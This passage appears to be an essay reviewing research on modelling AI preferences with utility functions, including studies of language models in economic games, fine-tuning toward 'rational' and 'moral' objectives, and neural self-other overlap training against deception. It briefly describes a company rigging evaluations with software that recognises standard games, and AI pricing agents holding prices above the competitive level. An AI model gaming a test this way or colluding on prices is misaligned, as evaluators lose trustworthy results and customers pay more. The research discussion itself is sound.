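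The reply works only if people can compare all their options. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job near her elderly mother and a more interesting one abroad. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for either job would decide it, but it doesn't. No function that gives each job a single number can represent this, because equal numbers would mean that the £100 decides it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several numbers or a range instead. A machine that represented her indecision could ask her about it or help her think it through, instead of choosing for her.

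The defenders are right that some utility function will represent people's choices when people can compare their options. Edelman and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that a function could include people's reasons only by distinguishing an impractically large number of situations. Their stronger argument is that a designer who excludes a choice because the person was addicted or badly informed has to decide what counts as addiction and how much information is enough. The designer can't settle this by consulting the person's preferences, because the designer is deciding which of those preferences to trust.

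Edelman and colleagues would write these judgements into the model from the start. Their "thick models of value" would record how values support one another, so a machine could represent that someone cares about her health in order to be there for her children. They also think plain written instructions, including OpenAI's Model Spec, lack the structure that reliable moral reasoning requires. But someone still has to decide what counts as a value and what is only a craving, and people will disagree about that too. The main advantage of their approach is that others could see and dispute the decision.

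Proponents of thick models admit that these are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built one. In one of their examples, an assistant asked about health infers that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. A utility function could represent either wish, but the assistant must identify the user's wish before it can choose the right function.

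## Language models tested and trained on economic games

The AI assistants in the last section run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but researchers can have it play the games economists use to study people and see which utility function would fit its choices.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, play the 18 games from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment in Tilburg. Six of these are sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. GPT-4o played all 18 games in each of 50 sessions, with a separate conversation for each game so that it had no record of the others. It stated its choices in both roles and predicted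 what other players would do. The researchers told GPT-4o that each point was worth 50 cents but did not pay it.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Returns cooperation as second mover | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates with a defector | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
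| Gives back in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Self-interest could explain some of GPT-4o's cooperation as first mover. It predicted that about two thirds of second movers would return cooperation and that a third would cooperate even with a defector. A selfish player who expected this would also have cooperated first in three of the six dilemmas. GPT-4o's choices as second mover are better evidence of unselfishness, because once the first player has cooperated, the second earns more by defecting. GPT-4o still cooperated 98% of the time in that position.

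GPT-4o's choices also varied little with the size of the gain from defecting. In one dilemma the second mover gets 45 by returning cooperation and 90 by defecting, and in another she gets 75 by returning cooperation and 80 by defecting. People returned cooperation 15% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, while GPT-4o did so 90% and 98% of the time.

o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from early 2025 that work through problems step by step, played almost exactly like *homo economicus*. They hardly ever cooperated, and they accepted every unequal offer. Since they had the same instructions as GPT-4o, generosity can't be a general trait of language models.

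All three models are well behind the newest ones, which may play differently. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast. They showed each model the results of five trust games and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They then used the answer to generate five new results to show the model, and repeated this 30 times. By then the starting examples no longer affected the answers, which therefore reflected the share the model would predict without evidence.

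Human trustees return about 37% on average. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less. This doesn't show that newer models are less generous, because a model that expects little from others may still return a lot itself. Even GPT-4.1's expectations predicted its own behaviour as a trustee only slightly better than the human figures did.

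### What the fitted weights mean

Lu and colleagues fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to these choices. GPT-4o's dislike of being behind (α) was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people. Its dislike of being ahead (β) was 0.61, compared with 0.24, and its Kantian weight (κ) was 0.05, compared with 0.10. Taken literally, these estimates mean that GPT-4o dislikes being ahead more than twice as much as people do and hardly minds being behind.

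Lu and colleagues advise against taking the numbers literally. They call the numbers "pseudo-true values", meaning the weights that best reproduce the choices assuming the formula is right. These weights need not correspond to anything inside GPT-4o.

A player who cared only about her own points and about not being ahead would return cooperation in all six dilemmas if her β were above about 0.56. Raising it to 0.9 would change none of those choices. Following the rule "cooperate with anyone who cooperates" would produce the same choices without any trade-off. We can estimate how much people mind being ahead because they stop cooperating when it would lose them too many points. GPT-4o almost never stopped, so we can infer much less from its choices about any such trade-off. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was following a fixed rule rather than considering what would happen if everyone acted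 as it did.

The same problem arises when researchers use a language model to study people. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, told a model that it had, for example, altruism of 2 out of 5 and risk aversion of 4 out of 5, and then had it play classic games. They looked for the trait levels that best matched 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from those games. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match. Altruism and fairness weren't needed, but the people may still have cared about them. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't by itself establish what motivates anyone.

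### How stable are a model's preferences?

A utility function is useful for prediction only if its weights stay roughly the same when the wording changes. GPT-4o's choices fail this test in one important respect. It cooperated with a defector 95% of the time under the original Tilburg instructions, but 2% of the time under a version that Lu and colleagues had rewritten to better suit a machine.

Lu and colleagues regard the results as robust because GPT-4o was very cooperative with both sets of instructions. But it looks like a conditional cooperator with one set and an unconditional cooperator with the other. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality would not cooperate with a defector, since doing so loses points and puts the player further behind. Unconditional cooperation therefore calls for a different kind of utility function, not just a different weight. Raising the stated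 value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made little difference, but the money was imaginary, so this is less reassuring than it sounds.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, an undated policy paper by Chen, Hansen and Lu on the same project, reports different weights for GPT-4o, with an α of 0.18, a β of 0.67 and a κ indistinguishable from zero. β is high in both papers, but GPT-4o's weight on being behind is about a fifth of people's in one paper and slightly higher than people's in the other.

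Chen and colleagues want independent evaluators to run economic games on AI systems before companies use them to set prices or negotiate. Each certificate would cover one version of a model with specific instructions, tools and tasks, and would lapse when any of these changed. That seems wise if changing the wording can make a model reward defectors instead of punishing them. Companies might also cheat by adding software that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. To guard against this, evaluators would vary the payoffs and the story, and be suspicious of fair play that stays the same whatever the payoffs. GPT-4o played this way even though no one was trying to cheat.

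Models that cooperate in an abstract game may also fail to cooperate in a more realistic one. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, with a story that gave them a moral reason to cooperate. The models often failed to do so, particularly when cooperating lowered their own payoff. A company that wants a dependable negotiator therefore learns little from a high cooperation rate in a single experiment.

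### Training on calculated choices

The simplest way to give a model a different objective is to describe it in the instructions. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone did the same. The self-interested version cooperated 66% of the time when it moved first, instead of 97%. But it still returned cooperation every time, which a self-interested player would never do in a game played once.

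This was a fairly weak test of prompting. The instructions named a personality but gave no formula, and GPT-4o had to reply in 20 characters or fewer, which left no room to work anything out. Lu and colleagues accept that a detailed prompt might do better, but object that it would have to spell out what to do in each new situation. They wanted a model that could apply one objective everywhere.

They therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further on new examples. They made a "rational agent" based on *homo economicus* and a "moral agent" based on *homo moralis* with a κ of 0.5. They trained each on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with the correct answers and the reasoning behind them. To work out the answers, they assumed that opponents would behave as the Tilburg subjects had predicted on average: 33% of first movers would cooperate, 28% of second movers would return cooperation,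 and 11% would cooperate with a defector.

Take a dilemma in which both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. *Homo economicus* always defects as second mover. As first mover she expects

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

from cooperating and

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

from defecting, so she cooperates. Counting both roles, her plan earns 51.2 on average against the expected opponents. If she returned cooperation as second mover, she would earn only 49.7.

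*Homo moralis* also asks what she would get if the other player had the same plan. With the selfish plan, she would get 34 going first and 90 going second, an average of 62. With the plan of returning cooperation, she would always get 81. She weights the two calculations equally, which gives the selfish plan a score of 56.6 and the cooperative one 65.3. She still defects against a defector. If both players followed her plan, nobody would defect first, so that part of it doesn't lower her payoff in the imagined case.

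After the training, Lu and colleagues had both agents play the 18 games and estimated their weights again.

| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| What the rational agent should have had | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| What the moral agent should have had | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The moral agent's κ came close to the intended value, but the agent kept much of GPT-4o's dislike of being ahead. The rational agent lost most of that dislike, but its κ rose instead of falling to zero as intended.

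In the prisoner's dilemmas, the moral agent returned cooperation 89% of the time. Most of the exceptions came in the dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 45, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. There it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. This is consistent with the formula, because two players who both plan to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second average 50 over the two roles, more than the 45 they would get from mutual cooperation.

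The rational agent correctly never returned cooperation, but it always cooperated when moving first, even when its own predictions implied that defecting would earn more. In the same dilemma, it predicted that about half of second movers would return cooperation and nearly half would cooperate with a defector. If those predictions were right, cooperating first would earn 27.5 and defecting would earn about 50. Lu and colleagues think they may have included too many training examples in which cooperating first was correct.

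Both agents did worse in games they had not trained on. The rational agent gave money back in 55% of trust games, though keeping it would have earned more. In the ultimatum game, it always refused a split of 85 to 15, even though refusing left it with 10 instead of 15. The moral agent refused that split 98% of the time, although Lu and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that a Kantian responder accepts any offer. So the training changed how the models played, but neither agent learned a utility function it could apply correctly to a new game.

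Chen and colleagues report that the training also raised the moral agent's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, from 0.22 to 0.84. This effect is hard to connect with economics. Perhaps learning to reason about universal rules makes a model more careful, but practice in reasoning step by step might have done the same. Training another copy on 400 ordinary arithmetic problems would help distinguish these explanations.

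### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also gave the agents a survey that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues had given to people, which asks respondents to imagine riding in a self-driving car that must either kill 20 pedestrians or sacrifice its passengers. All the models strongly favoured saving more lives. They differed more when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy each kind of car.

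| | Life-saving car, riding with family | Life-saving car, riding with a coworker | Passenger-protecting car, riding with family | Passenger-protecting car, riding with a coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Rational agent | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral agent | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

People mostly approved of the life-saving car but preferred to buy the one that protects its passengers. Lu and colleagues interpret the rational agent's answers as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. But a self-interested passenger would want the car that protects her regardless of who sits beside her, and the rational agent showed almost no interest in that car. The spread behind its average of 20 also implies an odd split, with answers of 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. The moral agent's even treatment of family and coworkers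 fits the theory better, though GPT-4o already treated them fairly evenly before the training.

The pricing experiment is closer to work that companies might really give to an AI agent. Two agents sell similar products, each of which costs 1 to make, and repeatedly set prices. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first sells

100 exp(8 − 4*p*₁) / [exp(8 − 4*p*₁) + exp(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1]

Two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. Lu and colleagues ran three sets of 300 rounds for each pair of identical agents under each of two prompts. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit. The other encouraged exploration and included the statement that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

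| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both prompts, and under the second they went below the competitive equilibrium. Lu and colleagues call this consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. But the formula they trained the agents on implies the opposite. A firm that imagines its rival charging the same price has less reason to fear being undercut, so it should charge more. If *s* is the share of customers that each firm gets, two *homo moralis* firms in a single round would settle on

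*p* = 1 + 1/[4 − 4(1 + κ)*s*]

A κ of 0 gives the competitive price of 1.47, a κ of 1 gives the monopoly price of 1.93, and the κ of 0.5 used in training gives about 1.71. Two firms with a sympathy weight λ of 0.5 for each other would charge that same price. Customers are not players in this game, so neither the Kantian nor the altruist takes them into account.

The low prices may be good for customers, but they are not evidence that the agent learned *homo moralis*. It may have picked up a looser idea of good behaviour from the training examples. It also tended to settle on a price and keep it, which could lose its owner money. When Lu and colleagues paired a moral agent with a rational one and stressed long-run profit, the moral agent held its price steady, which let the rational agent keep its own price high and earn more.

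### Rewards, overlap and altruism features

Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained language models by rewarding moral choices instead of showing them worked answers. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they designed separate rewards for utilitarian and duty-based morality. In a prisoner's dilemma, a utilitarian reward could be the sum of both players' points, and a duty-based reward could subtract points for defecting against a cooperator. As the earlier examples showed, the utilitarian reward leads an agent to cooperate with everyone, while the duty-based one can lead it to cooperate only with cooperators.

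Tennant and colleagues found that what the model learned carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* considers this weak evidence of a general moral outlook, because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games. The trouble that Lu and colleagues' agents had with ultimatum games supports this criticism. *MoralReason* also criticizes both teams for training models on their final choices and neglecting the reasoning. That seems unfair to Lu and colleagues, whose examples included every step.

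*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) proposes a training method closer to Hume's sympathy, in which an idea of another person's feeling becomes the feeling itself. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about someone else, measured how much its internal activity differed between the two, and fine-tuned it to reduce the difference. They did this with three models and tested each on 250 versions of a scenario in which it could deceive someone.

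Even a large fall in deception would not show that such a model cared about anyone. To deceive people, a model has to represent them as believing something it does not believe itself. Training that blurs the difference between self and other therefore makes deception harder, whether or not the model gives any weight to the other person's welfare. It could also make the model less helpful, since an assistant needs to notice when a user is mistaken or wants something unusual. Smith's sympathy avoids this problem because the spectator who pities the laughing madman knows that the madman feels differently.

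Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that affect its generosity, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. As dictator, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with neutral instructions, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish.

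They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish conditions. Then they kept the instructions the same and replaced the activity of some of those features with activity from the other condition. Replacing 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving under the generous instructions by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a similar number of features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048.

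Zhang and colleagues also combined features into a single adjustment they could apply in either direction. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when they applied the adjustment in the generous direction and 2.8% when they reversed it. The adjustment also raised and lowered contributions in a public goods game, but hardly affected the answers to three arithmetic puzzles.

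This is better evidence about what produces the choices than a fitted utility function, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its choices changed. But "altruism" may be the wrong name for what they changed. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment towards generosity made the model demand more as a responder, yet an altruist has no reason to refuse an offer, since refusing leaves both players with less. The adjustment also moved dictators towards an equal split, and some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal". The researchers may therefore have changed something more like a rule of fair division. All this comes from one small and fairly old model, so it is unclear whether larger ones work the same way.

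### Playing on someone else's behalf

In all these experiments, the model's "own" payoff was a number in a prompt. When a model acts for a person, the payoff is that person's money. If a model with GPT-4o's measured β negotiates for Harriet, its aversion to being ahead becomes a reluctance to let Harriet do better than the other side, and it could give away money she needs. Lu and colleagues cite other research in which language models overpaid in negotiations.

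In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked what people consider appropriate when a language model plays for someone. They used Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people for guessing the most common rating. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person made the division, and others read that the person had handed the decision to a language model.

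Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But they rated every division that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when a model made it. The difference was largest around the middle, including at the equal split, where it was about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since an equal split isn't stingy, some of the disapproval may have been for letting a machine decide at all.

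In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They found it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people thought such offers unfair to the person the model was acting for. When the model was the responder, people thought it acceptable for the model to refuse offers on its owner's behalf.

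These were judgements about norms, and people may behave differently when they have money to lose. In an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI system than from a person, and less likely to refuse high ones. Still, Niszczota and Antoniou's results count against two simple objectives for a delegate. People disapproved when the delegate took as much as possible for its owner, and they had some sympathy for refusing an offer that gave away too much of the owner's money.

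A better objective would start with the owner's interests, including her concern for other people, rather than with whatever generosity the developer's training happened to leave in the model. If Harriet wants to sell her car to a student for less than it is worth, her delegate should help her. If she is selling it to pay for an operation, the delegate should try to get a good price. Wicksteed's non-tuism allows for both, since people can bargain hard without being selfish.

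Her delegate would also need limits that she can't remove, such as a ban on lying to the buyer. The pricing experiment is a reason to make those limits protect people outside the bargain too. Two GPT-4o agents told only to pursue long-run profit charged about 25% more than the competitive price, and no delegate represented the customers who would have paid the higher price.
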